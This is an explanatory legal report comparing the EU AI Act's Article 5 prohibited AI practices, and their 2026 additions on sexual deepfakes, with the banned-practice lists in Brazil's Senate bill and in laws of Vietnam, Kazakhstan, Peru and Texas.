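# Which countries have copied the EU AI Act's banned practices, from Brazil to South Korea

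## What the EU AI Act bans and what counts as copying it

The EU AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. Most systems face no new requirements. Chatbots and image generators are subject to disclosure rules. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal, but the organisations that build and use them must meet a long list of requirements. Article 5 contains a short list of prohibited practices, which are uses of AI that the Act bans regardless of any safeguards.

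Several other governments have included their own lists of banned AI practices in laws or bills. How closely these lists match the EU's depends on conditions and exceptions that do not appear in the headings of Article 5.

### The eight bans of 2024

Article 5 as the EU passed it in 2024, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, has eight points.

| Point | What it bans | Main limit or exception |
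|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that push people into decisions they would not otherwise take | Only where significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities | Distorting people's behaviour by way of their age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same threshold of harm |
| (c) Social scoring | Rating people over time on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse because of the score | Only where the bad treatment comes in an unrelated context, or is unjustified or out of proportion |
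| (d) Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend from profiling or personality traits | Only where the prediction rests on these alone |
| (e) Face scraping | Building or enlarging face recognition databases with images from the internet or CCTV | Only untargeted scraping |
| (f) Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses stay legal |
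| (g) Biometric categorisation | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets stays legal |
| (h) Real-time remote biometric identification | Police identifying people at a distance, live, in public places | Three exceptions, with prior authorisation |

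The limits narrow these bans considerably. Under point (d), software may not mark someone as a future burglar based on a personality profile, but it may help a detective weigh facts that already tie a suspect to a break-in. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also interpret point (e) narrowly, so that it does not cover scraping voices or collecting faces only to train models, without identifying anyone. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means, but they are the most detailed interpretation available.

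Points (a) to (g) apply to both sellers and users of a system, in business and in government. They also apply to foreign companies that sell into the EU or whose system's output is used there. Point (h) prohibits only the use of live identification for law enforcement, not its manufacture or sale. The Act exempts purely personal use, research before a product reaches the market, and systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

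Point (h) also has the longest exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing persons and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in one of 16 serious offences, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Each use requires a national law that permits it, an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights, an entry in an EU database, and approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if the request is refused they must stop and delete all data and results. In a member state that passes no such law, police cannot use any of these exceptions.

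The bans have applied to both old and new systems since 2 February 2025. The guidelines give 2 August 2025 as the start of penalties, and the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 for the rules on enforcement. The dates differ because the Act's chapter on fines took effect a year before its chapter on market surveillance, which includes the powers to investigate. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year into the bans, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

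### Two more bans in 2026

The list now has ten points. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law that mostly simplifies and postpones other parts of the Act, added points (ba) and (bb). Point (ba) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The only exception is for defences under national law, such as those covering police investigations or tests of a system's safeguards. Brazil's bill had already put such systems on its own list. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), both bans would apply from 2 December 2026.

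The bans clearly cover apps that exist to undress people in photographs. A general-purpose image tool falls under them only if it meets two conditions. Such output must be a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the tool's design, training or features, without significant technical modification. The tool must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that comes to light. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) mention safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection.

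A generator that turns a colleague's holiday photo into a nude on request, without any safeguards, may not be on the EU market. The same model is allowed with good filters, even if users occasionally get past them, provided that the company fixes the flaws. An organisation that deliberately bypasses the filters breaks the ban itself, but one that uses an unfiltered tool to draw landscapes does not. It is unclear how much failure the law allows. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and a company with an imperfect filter will presumably rely on the recital.

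The amendment came before the review of the list by the Commission, the EU's executive. Article 112, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to consider every year whether Article 5 needs changing. According to *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for the first review. It published the review on 20 May 2026 as COM(2026) 234.

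The European Commission set a two-part test for adding a ban to Article 5 of the EU AI Act. First, a new or emerging practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights and not already be covered by Article 5. Second, other EU legislation must leave a gap in addressing the practice. Even if a practice meets both conditions, only the EU legislature can amend the article to ban it.

Few of those consulted wanted more practices banned. Most member states in the responsible working group saw no need for additions, and nine said so in writing, mainly because the bans were too new to judge. One suggested banning AI for making malware. A public consultation in the summer of 2025 drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% proposed additions, such as emotion recognition in migration control. That low share is weak evidence that respondents were satisfied with the list, because the Commission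 counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied.

The review did find a gap in how the bans cover nude deepfakes. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents in a database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and asked whether points (a) and (b) already covered systems that make sexual fakes of real people or child abuse material. It concluded in section 3.3.3 that they did not. Those points require that a system distort somebody's behaviour, and a fake nude harms the person in it without making her do anything. The Commission still promised only to analyse this "potential regulatory gap" further.

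By then, negotiators had agreed on the final text of the amendment, on 7 May, according to Amnesty International's *EU* (2026). Amnesty and eight other organisations wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package as a rollback of safeguards. The package also postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force three days later.

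### What counts as a copy

In this report, a clause in another law is a counterpart if it bans substantially the same practice as a clause of Article 5. How closely the two match depends on the answers to four questions.

- Does it name the same practice? A general ban on harmful AI is too vague to match point (c). A law that puts social scoring in its high-risk class has regulated the practice and left it legal.
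- Does it bind the same actors? Point (c) applies to companies and public bodies alike. A ban on scoring by government agencies alone leaves out the private half.
- How wide are the exceptions? If police may use live face recognition wherever some other statute allows it, the ban lasts until the legislature passes that statute. EU countries also need a national law, but it cannot go beyond the three exceptions.
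- Is the text in force? A bill binds nobody, and neither does soft law, meaning guidelines and principles without a legal penalty.

The answers can differ, since a law may repeat the European wording almost exactly but exempt the police, and a bill may be stricter than Article 5 but never pass. A country that modelled its list on the 2024 text should not be judged strictly for omitting points (ba) and (bb), which that text did not contain.

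Where clauses do match, the usual explanation is the Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one product for the whole world is cheaper than two, or other states may enact similar laws. Some of the bans can spread only through legislation. Point (h), for example, restrains only the police and leaves cameras legal, so camera manufacturers have nothing to change. The ban on sexual deepfakes could spread either way, since a company that builds filters for Europe may well leave them on for everybody.

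A similar clause does not by itself prove copying. San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, so a legislature could have taken the idea from there. Brazil's draft addressed child abuse material before the EU did. Better evidence would be an odd phrase in both texts that two drafters would not write independently (such as "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness"), the same order of points, or a statement by the drafters that they worked from the European text.

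### Two test cases

In the EU, police may not use cameras in a town square to compare every passing face, live, with a list of people wanted for simple theft. The exception for suspects covers only the 16 offences in the European Commission's *List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)*, which is Annex II of the Act. Theft is not on the list, and the closest offence that is listed is organised or armed robbery. A long sentence for theft under national law would not make the scanning legal, because the offence must also be on the list.

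The European Commission's guidelines include an example of a narrower police search that the Commission still considers unlawful. After a run of burglaries, officers make a composite face from witnesses' descriptions and run live facial recognition at a few places in the neighbourhood for one weekend. Although the search is limited in target, area and time, burglary is not on the list of crimes for which the Act allows it.

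Small changes in the facts can change whether the ban in point (h) applies. Police who search recorded footage afterwards are using a high-risk system, which is not prohibited. A shopping mall that looks for shoplifters on its own behalf is not engaged in law enforcement, so point (h) does not apply, although data protection law may well stop it, as it stopped a Dutch supermarket. The ban does apply if the police entrust the mall with the search. The Act does not cover an intelligence agency that uses the same cameras purely for national security. Ireland and Denmark, which have opt-outs from EU policing law, may decide not to apply point (h).

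In the other case, an employer points webcams at its staff and uses software to infer their emotions. This too is illegal in the EU, under point (f), and the guidelines give almost the same example, a call centre that tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice. The ban also protects job applicants and people on probation, and it covers software that monitors a team's mood in video calls, even where the aim is to prevent conflict. The employer cannot use the vendor's terms as a defence, whether or not they forbade such use.

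The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission generously adds another, which is not in the article itself: a company may use emotion recognition to train staff if personnel managers never see the results and the results don't affect anyone's job. Some systems fall outside the definition of emotion recognition. Detecting a driver's fatigue does not count, because fatigue is a physical state, and neither does counting how often a newsreader smiles. A call centre may also analyse its customers' voices for anger. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes the rhythm of a worker's typing but not the words she types, so point (f) does not stop an employer from judging her mood from what she writes.

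## Brazil's bill and its list of "excessive risk" systems

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has not voted on it, so it is not yet law. Like the EU AI Act, the bill sorts AI systems by risk. Article 13 bans "excessive risk" systems, and Article 14 lists the high-risk ones.

Article 13 of Brazil's bill contains seven bans. Five have a counterpart in the 2024 text of Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The sixth, on systems for child sexual abuse material, was in the Senate's text about a year and a half before the EU adopted its own ban. The seventh, on autonomous weapons, has no European equivalent. Brazil left out the EU's bans on face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

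### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

A committee of jurists drafted the first text after studying earlier Brazilian proposals and foreign regulations. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. Privacy Security Academy's memo *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called the bill "largely inspired by European legislation".

The bill's wording supports this. An early draft, as summarised by the law firm Covington & Burling, banned AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques or exploit the vulnerabilities of specific groups. Article 5 of the EU AI Act begins with the same two practices in the same order, and two drafters are unlikely to have chosen the phrase "subliminal techniques" independently. The Senate later cut that phrase, but its text still uses a European term in places. Brazilian statutes call a human being a *pessoa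 natural*, whereas the Portuguese version of EU law uses *pessoa singular*, the term current in Portugal. Article 13 of the Senate text uses the Brazilian term everywhere except in the ban on crime prediction, which refers to *pessoas singulares*. The European term also appears in the high-risk list, in the items on profiling and emotion recognition, so somebody evidently worked from the Portuguese translation.

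Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur (the member who drafts a committee's version of a bill), combined ten bills in a first redraft on 24 April 2024, according to Mondaq's *Senate Commission Presents Substitute for Artificial Intelligence Act*. Some changes between the 2023 bill and the final text loosened the rules. A summary by the law firm BMA shows that the 2023 bill required every supplier to assess a system's risk before selling or using it. The Senate made this assessment optional.

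The bans on harmful influence also became narrower. The digital law specialist Patricia Peck, in *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, her slides for a Senate hearing, quoted a draft that covered conduct that causes harm or is likely to. The final text covers only conduct that causes harm. Live biometric identification moved from seventh in the draft's list to fourth because the drafters grouped four of the bans under one heading, "with the purpose of". They probably added the purpose condition at that point.

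Gomes defended his last redraft, of 28 November 2024, as a balance between fundamental rights and room for technological development, Brasil de Fato reported. The committee approved the text on 5 December (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*). The full Senate approved it on 10 December in a symbolic vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Three senators spoke against it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*.

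### The seven bans

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian digital rights groups, reproduces the Senate's wording in full in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, its briefing for deputies.

| Article 13 | Counterpart in Article 5 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I(a) Inducing harmful behaviour | Point (a) | Needs a harmful purpose, but no manipulative technique |
| I(b) Exploiting vulnerabilities | Point (b) | Covers any vulnerability |
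| I(c) Crime prediction | Point (d) | Covers groups, and scores that rest on past behaviour |
| I(d) Child sexual abuse material | Point (bb), added in 2026 | Depends on purpose, not on safeguards |
| II Social scoring | Point (c) | Binds public bodies only |
| III Autonomous weapons | None | The EU Act exempts purely military systems |
| IV Real-time remote biometric identification | Point (h) | Wider exceptions, but not limited to the police |

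Article 13 bans developing, deploying and using these systems. Article 1 weakens the ban on development by exempting research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.

The first two bans are in some ways broader than the European ones. Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm. Item I(a) of Brazil's bill could ban an app that openly dares teenagers to climb pylons, and it covers harm to anybody's health, safety or other fundamental rights. Item I(b) covers "any" vulnerability, while the EU names age, disability and social or economic situation.

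The heading narrows the bans to systems created for a prohibited purpose. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that this condition makes the bans depend on intent, which is hard to prove, instead of on the damage done. Its main example is item I(d), under which a tool that produces child abuse images would be legal as long as nobody created it for that purpose. The EU's 2026 ban instead depends on foreseeable output and missing safeguards, which an authority can test without proving the developer's intent.

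The objection is a good one, but it may overstate the gap. The purpose could also be the user's, since Article 13 bans the *use* of AI systems "with the purpose of" enabling such material. On that reading, someone who uses an ordinary image generator to make such material breaks the ban, whatever its developer intended. Item I(b) has a looser condition, because it applies where inducing the harmful behaviour is the objective "or the effect". The first paragraph after the list also requires developers to adopt measures to curb the use of their systems for any of the banned practices, so the developer of a general image tool would have some duty to install filters. The article doesn't specify how effective they must be, and a developer could presumably comply with much weaker filters than the EU requires.

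Peck, by contrast, found the bans too open-ended for absolute prohibitions, because so much depends on context. She warned that companies making long-term investments could not be sure how regulators would classify their systems. Coalizão Direitos na Rede read the bill as allowing bans to be added to the list, unlike the EU's, but not removed from it.

Brazil's ban falls furthest short of the European one on social scoring. Item II stops public bodies from rating people on social behaviour or personality through a "universal score" that decides their access to goods, services and public policies, where this is illegitimate or disproportionate. A city would break it by ranking residents on their conduct and moving those with low ratings down the housing queue. Because the ban covers only public bodies, it would not stop a private letting platform from rejecting tenants for their behaviour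 on social media, which point (c) of the EU Act's Article 5 could prohibit. A public agency with a separate score for one benefit might also argue that its score is not universal. Private scoring may escape the stricter duties for high-risk systems too, since credit scoring is no longer on the high-risk list. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants it put back.

The bill contradicts itself on crime prediction by listing some of the same systems as both banned and high-risk. Item I(c) bans assessing the personality traits, characteristics or past behaviour, "criminal or not", of individuals or groups to estimate their risk of offending or reoffending. This is much stricter than the EU's ban, which covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Read literally, item I(c) rules out a reoffending score based on a prisoner's record. But item X of the high-risk list covers systems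 that authorities use in investigations to predict whether an offence will occur or recur, based on profiles of individuals.

Both clauses seem to go back to one item in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. That item classified police systems as high-risk if they were used for "predicting the occurrence or reoccurrence of an actual or potential criminal offence" from profiles, or for assessing the personality traits, characteristics or past criminal behaviour of people or groups. The Brazilian text bans the second use and leaves the first legal. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants Article 13 to ban predicting crimes from personal profiles as well, because it says such systems reinforce racism. Without that change, a court would have to decide which clause prevails. A police force would no doubt cite item X, and might add that the ban covers only systems meant to score people, not those meant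 to solve a case.

Of the three practices that the bill leaves off its banned list, emotion recognition is at least classed as high-risk. Article 13 would not stop a company from scraping social media to build a face database, or from using photographs to sort people by presumed religion or sexual orientation. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, may limit both practices but does not ban them outright.

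### Live face recognition by the police

Item IV, like the EU AI Act, bans real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, but its exceptions cover most of the uses a police force would want.

| Situation | Brazil's bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a suspect | Any offence above the class of minor ones, with a judge's prior order, reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other means of proof | 16 listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
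| Victims and missing persons | Victims of any crime, and missing persons | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
| Threats | Serious and imminent threat to life or physical integrity | Specific and imminent threat to life, or a foreseeable terrorist attack |
| Offender caught in the act | Crimes that carry more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge | No separate exception |
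| Fugitives and warrants | Escaped defendants, arrest warrants and restrictions ordered by a court, for any offence | Only for the 16 listed offences |

Brazil's conditions for investigations are demanding, and the requirement that no other proof be available is arguably stricter than anything in Article 5. The exception for warrants offsets this by being much looser. It has no list of offences or minimum sentence, and it requires no separate approval to use the cameras, since a judge has already signed the warrant.

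Police who scan a town square for people wanted for simple theft would therefore break the law in the EU, but could do it legally in Brazil if everyone on the list is wanted under an arrest warrant. If the people are only suspects, the police would need a judge's order and evidence against each of them, which would be hard to provide for a long list. It is less clear whether Brazil would allow the weekend search for a burglar with a composite face, which the European Commission considers unlawful. A Brazilian judge could authorise it in principle, but a drawing based on witnesses' descriptions may not be reasonable evidence that any particular person took part in the burglary.

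The final paragraph of Article 13 requires any use under the exceptions to be proportionate, strictly necessary and under judicial control, and the public official responsible must review the algorithm's inferences. A court could rely on these limits to stop a city from scanning everyone all year to find a few fugitives. But the exception for warrants could still justify permanent cameras, because there are always warrants outstanding and the software has to check every face in a crowd to find one wanted person. The European exceptions, which require separate approvals, do not justify permanent cameras in this way.

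Coalizão Direitos na Rede's main complaint is that the exceptions leave the ban with little effect, because they would legalise much of the face recognition already in use in Brazil. The coalition also sees a "normative limbo", because the bill gives the excepted uses neither a risk level nor specific governance rules. The EU, by contrast, requires an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights and an entry in a database. The coalition argues that errors fall mainly on Black Brazilians, and it cites press reports of wrongful stops, including those of a man detained in a stadium and an elderly man in São Paulo whom the system mistook for a fugitive rapist. The exception for warrants would make searches like the one in São Paulo legal. The coalition wants to ban live identification for public security without any exception.

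Item IV is stricter than point (h) in one respect, because it does not limit the ban to particular users and all four exceptions concern policing, court orders or emergencies. Peck asked what this would mean for shops, bank branches, schools and football stadiums, or for drones that monitor farms and factories. Read literally, the Senate's text would forbid a shopping mall to use live face recognition to look for known shoplifters, which point (h) does not ban. Peck thought the text was unclear on such uses and suggested naming permitted ones, such as security protocols and the protection of children and elderly people. The coalition's redraft would allow the mall to do this, perhaps by accident, because it adds the words "for purposes of public security", which limit the ban to that field.

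### Emotion recognition at work

Brazil's bill would classify an employer's use of webcams to infer staff emotions as high-risk rather than ban it. Item XI of the high-risk list covers biometric systems for emotion recognition, excluding only those that solely confirm a specific person's identity. The bill has no separate rule for emotion recognition in workplaces or schools. The employer could keep using the webcams after meeting the bill's duties for high-risk systems, unless labour or data protection law prevented it.

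Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to ban emotion recognition because, it argues, research shows that nobody can read emotions from a face, and expressions differ between cultures. It compares the technology to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who claimed to recognise born criminals by their features. Its proposed clause covers "public or semi-open" environments, with an exception for supervised clinical use, so it might not cover an employer using the technology in an ordinary office, which is arguably neither. Copying the EU's wording, "workplace and education institutions", would be a better way to achieve the European result. Peck, by contrast, said that even the high-risk label could significantly raise costs for nurseries, schools and homes for the elderly, which ought to benefit from using the technology to improve safety.

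### Sexual deepfakes and the optional risk assessment

Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) supports the bill and its list of bans. Its members come from government, companies and civil society. In a technical note of March 2026, the committee asked for an additional ban on systems for making or spreading nude or sexual content without the express consent of the people shown. It pointed out that item I(d) protects children but that no clause specifically protects women, who are more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes. It also cited SaferNet Brasil's count of 16 cases of sexual deepfakes in schools, with 72 victims in ten states.

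CGI.br's proposal resembles the ban that the EU adopted a few months later, but would go further by covering implied and suggestive content as well as explicit images. The committee would insert it as a fifth item under "with the purpose of", so an app sold for undressing people in photographs would clearly be illegal. A general image generator with no filters, which the EU's ban does cover, probably would not be, unless a court considered the user's purpose.

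CGI.br and Coalizão Direitos na Rede both want to make the preliminary risk assessment compulsory again. Under Article 12, a company "may" carry one out, and doing so counts as good practice that can earn benefits such as priority in conformity checks. CGI.br calls this a contradiction in a law based on risk, because the assessment is how a company finds out whether its system is banned, high-risk or neither. It proposes a short check against the lists, simpler still for small firms, rather than a full impact assessment. The bans would apply with or without an assessment, but a compulsory check would affect how early a company notices a problem and whether it can later claim that it did not check.

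Penalties would be lighter than in the EU. The bill would cap fines at R$50 million (roughly €8 million) per violation and, for a company, at 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, compared with 7% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act. For a large foreign developer, having its system suspended is probably the greater threat. BMA's summary of the 2023 bill lists temporary or permanent suspension among the sanctions, along with a ban on processing particular databases.

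### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). A vote planned for 27 May 2026 did not take place. On 9 June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda and talks with the Senate were continuing (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Senate is still involved because any amendment by the Chamber sends the bill back there.

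By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber still had not voted in early December. The Senate's wording of Article 13 is therefore the only version either house has passed, and its bans have no start date.

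The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's standing rules shelve many unfinished bills at that point but exempt those that came from the Senate, so PL 2338/2023 should remain pending. Newly elected deputies would then decide on it, and they may want their own rapporteur and text.

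## Bans already in force in Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Peru and Texas

The AI bans in Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Peru and Texas all took effect between 1 January and 1 March 2026. Kazakhstan's and Peru's are the closest to Article 5 of the EU AI Act and repeat parts of its wording. The original Texas bill copied much of Article 5, but the legislature narrowed the bans so that most apply only to the government or only where there is bad intent. Vietnam's bans overlap with the EU's mainly on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

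| Point of Article 5 | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Peru | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmful manipulation | Only with faked people or events | Yes | Yes, even without harm | Only deliberate incitement to self-harm, violence or crime |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| (c) Social scoring | No | Yes, unless another law allows it | Yes | Government only |
| (d) Crime prediction | No | No | Yes | No |
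| (e) Face scraping | Only through other laws | Yes, in its data protection law | No | Government only, and only if it infringes a right |
| (f) Emotion recognition | No | Only without consent | No, high-risk instead | No |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | No | Only for discrimination | Yes | No |
| (h) Real-time remote biometric identification | No | No | Yes, with wide exceptions | No, because data from video does not count |
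| (ba), (bb) Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Only through other laws | Only through other laws | No | Only tools built solely for this |

### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed Law 134/2025/QH15 on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's news portal, VGP, has published a full translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Article 7 lists the prohibited acts, two of which resemble the first two EU bans.

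The first banned practice is using fakes that simulate real people or events to deceive or manipulate people "intentionally and systematically", where this causes serious harm. A gang that clones voices to defraud pensioners would break this rule. The EU's point (a) is broader, since it also covers manipulation that involves no fakes and cases where harm is only likely. The second is exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups in order to harm them or others. Unlike the EU, Vietnam names ethnic minorities among these groups, but it leaves out people in a difficult social or economic situation, whom the EU includes.

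The rest of Article 7 takes little from Article 5. It bans false content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. The authorities could use this clause against political deepfakes and perhaps against critics. Article 7 also bans disabling human oversight of an AI system and hiding information that the law requires companies to disclose. Several other items, such as the ban on training AI with data in breach of data protection or copyright rules, only repeat existing law. Article 7 does not mention social scoring, crime prediction, emotion recognition or biometric surveillance.

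*Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, an analysis by the lawyers Le and Do for the privacy association IAPP, calls the law a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". The law firm Baker McKenzie, in a client note that Do also worked on, points out that the law has no "unacceptable" risk category like the EU's. These views are compatible. Le and Do base their description on the law's risk classes, and the terms "provider" and "deployer" also match the EU's. The missing category matters little in itself, since a list of prohibited acts can have the same effect. But the law leaves out most of the practices on the EU's list, which weakens the case for a Brussels effect on the bans.

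Vietnamese police could therefore scan a town square for people wanted for simple theft without breaking Article 7, unless another law forbids it. The AI law may not apply to them, because Article 1 exempts AI used solely for "national defense, security, and cipher purposes". If "security" includes ordinary policing, this exemption is much wider than the EU's, which covers only military, defence and national security purposes. If the law does apply and the system is high-risk, the police must publish an impact assessment, leaving out any state secrets.

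An employer could also use webcams to infer employees' emotions. The software might count as high-risk, depending on a list that the prime minister must issue under the law.

Vietnam's law sets no fines. Article 29 provides for administrative sanctions, prosecution and compensation, and leaves the details of the administrative sanctions to the government. Companies whose systems were already running on 1 March 2026 have a year to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. It is unclear whether this grace period covers the bans. If it does, Vietnam is more lenient than the EU, whose bans applied to old and new systems from the same day. The authorities can still suspend an old system they think could cause serious harm.

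### Kazakhstan

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 17 November 2025. It came into force on 18 January 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). Article 17(3) bans creating or operating an AI system that has any of seven "functional capabilities".

The ban on social scoring shows the European influence most clearly. It covers assessing and classifying people over time based on their social behaviour or their "known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics", and the EU text differs by only a few words. The first two items, on manipulation and vulnerability, also follow the EU's order. They are stricter than the EU's points (a) and (b), which require significant harm, because a threat of any harm is enough.

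The social scoring ban is also stricter, because it applies even if the score does not lead to unfair treatment. Read literally, it might cover a bank that rates borrowers on their past conduct. But unlike the EU's ban, it has an exception for "cases provided for by the laws", so parliament can permit any kind of scoring by passing a statute.

Item 5 of Kazakhstan's list bans using biometric data to infer race, political views, religion or "any other circumstances", but only for the purpose of discrimination. The EU's point (g) does not require that purpose. A company that sorted photographs by presumed religion out of curiosity would break the EU's ban but probably not Kazakhstan's. Items 4 and 7 ban systems that process personal data illegally or produce illegal output, so their scope depends on other laws.

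One of those laws, Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), which Tokayev signed on the same day, has a counterpart to the EU's ban on face scraping. It amended the data protection law to ban building databases by "inappropriate extraction" of personal data from public sources. The English version is a rough translation, and the original wording may well be closer to the EU's term, "untargeted". Kazakhstan's ban covers all personal data, while the EU's covers only facial images.

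Because the ban's wording covers capabilities, a literal reading would prohibit the many general-purpose models that can guess a person's mood from a photograph, whatever people used them for. Regulators will presumably look at what a system does in practice. Article 18 suggests this approach, since it requires owners who find a risk of a banned function to limit the damage, if necessary by shutting the system down.

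The same amending law allows the police to act in the first test case, because it permits biometric identification in public places to protect the constitutional order, public order, people's rights, public health or morals, and looking for thieves fits easily under public order. The clause has no list of offences and does not require a judge's approval, so the weekend search for a burglar would also be legal. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford reports that the interior ministry already operates a national video system with face recognition in public spaces. The clause is stricter on private companies than the EU's point (h), which applies only to law enforcement. A shop wanting to recognise its regular customers by their faces would need their consent.

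The employer with webcams would need consent, because item 6 bans determining a person's emotions without it, again with an exception for cases that other laws allow. The ban applies in every setting, so it also protects callers whose voices a call centre analyses for anger, which the EU's ban does not. It protects employees less well than the EU's ban, under which their consent makes no difference. A Kazakh employer can ask staff to sign a consent form, and few will refuse.

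Penalties are the weakest part of the law, which refers to other statutes for liability. According to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the two main provisions in a new article of the code of administrative offences punishes failure to disclose AI-generated content. The other applies when AI harms people's health or well-being, or produces false, discriminatory or otherwise harmful information. Neither punishes operating a banned system as such, so the operator of a social scoring system that had not yet harmed anybody might escape a fine. An individual pays 64,875 tenge, a little over $100, for a first offence.

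Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* reported that the draft law would ban fully autonomous systems, meaning those outside their owner's control. The EU has no such ban. The final text allows systems whose decisions nobody can correct or cancel and leaves the rules for them to other laws.

### Peru

Peru's bans are in Article 23 of the regulation that implements Law 31814, a short statute passed in 2023 to promote AI. The prime minister's office issued the regulation as the *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025). It came into force on 22 January 2026, according to Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Many of the regulation's other duties start later, but Article 23 is not on the list of delayed provisions.

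Article 23 bans six "improper uses". Four cover practices on the EU's list: manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, biometric categorisation together with social scoring, live biometric identification, and crime prediction. The other two are autonomous lethal systems in civilian settings and mass surveillance that lacks a legal basis or disproportionately affects fundamental rights.

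As in Brazil's bill, a foreign term shows that some of the Peruvian decree's text came from the EU AI Act. Peruvian law calls a human being a *persona natural*, and the decree usually does too. But its ban on crime prediction uses *persona física*, the term in the Act's Spanish version, and describes profiling in nearly the same words as that version.

Peru's bans on manipulation and crime prediction are wider than the EU's. The manipulation ban does not require harm. CELE's *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), a report from a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, warns that it could catch news recommendations, targeted political advertising and chatbots that promote a point of view. The crime prediction ban omits the EU's word "solely", so a prediction based on a personality profile would be illegal even if it also used another fact. Police may still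 use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to an existing crime. Social scoring by companies or public bodies is illegal if it contributes to discriminatory or disproportionate results that violate fundamental rights.

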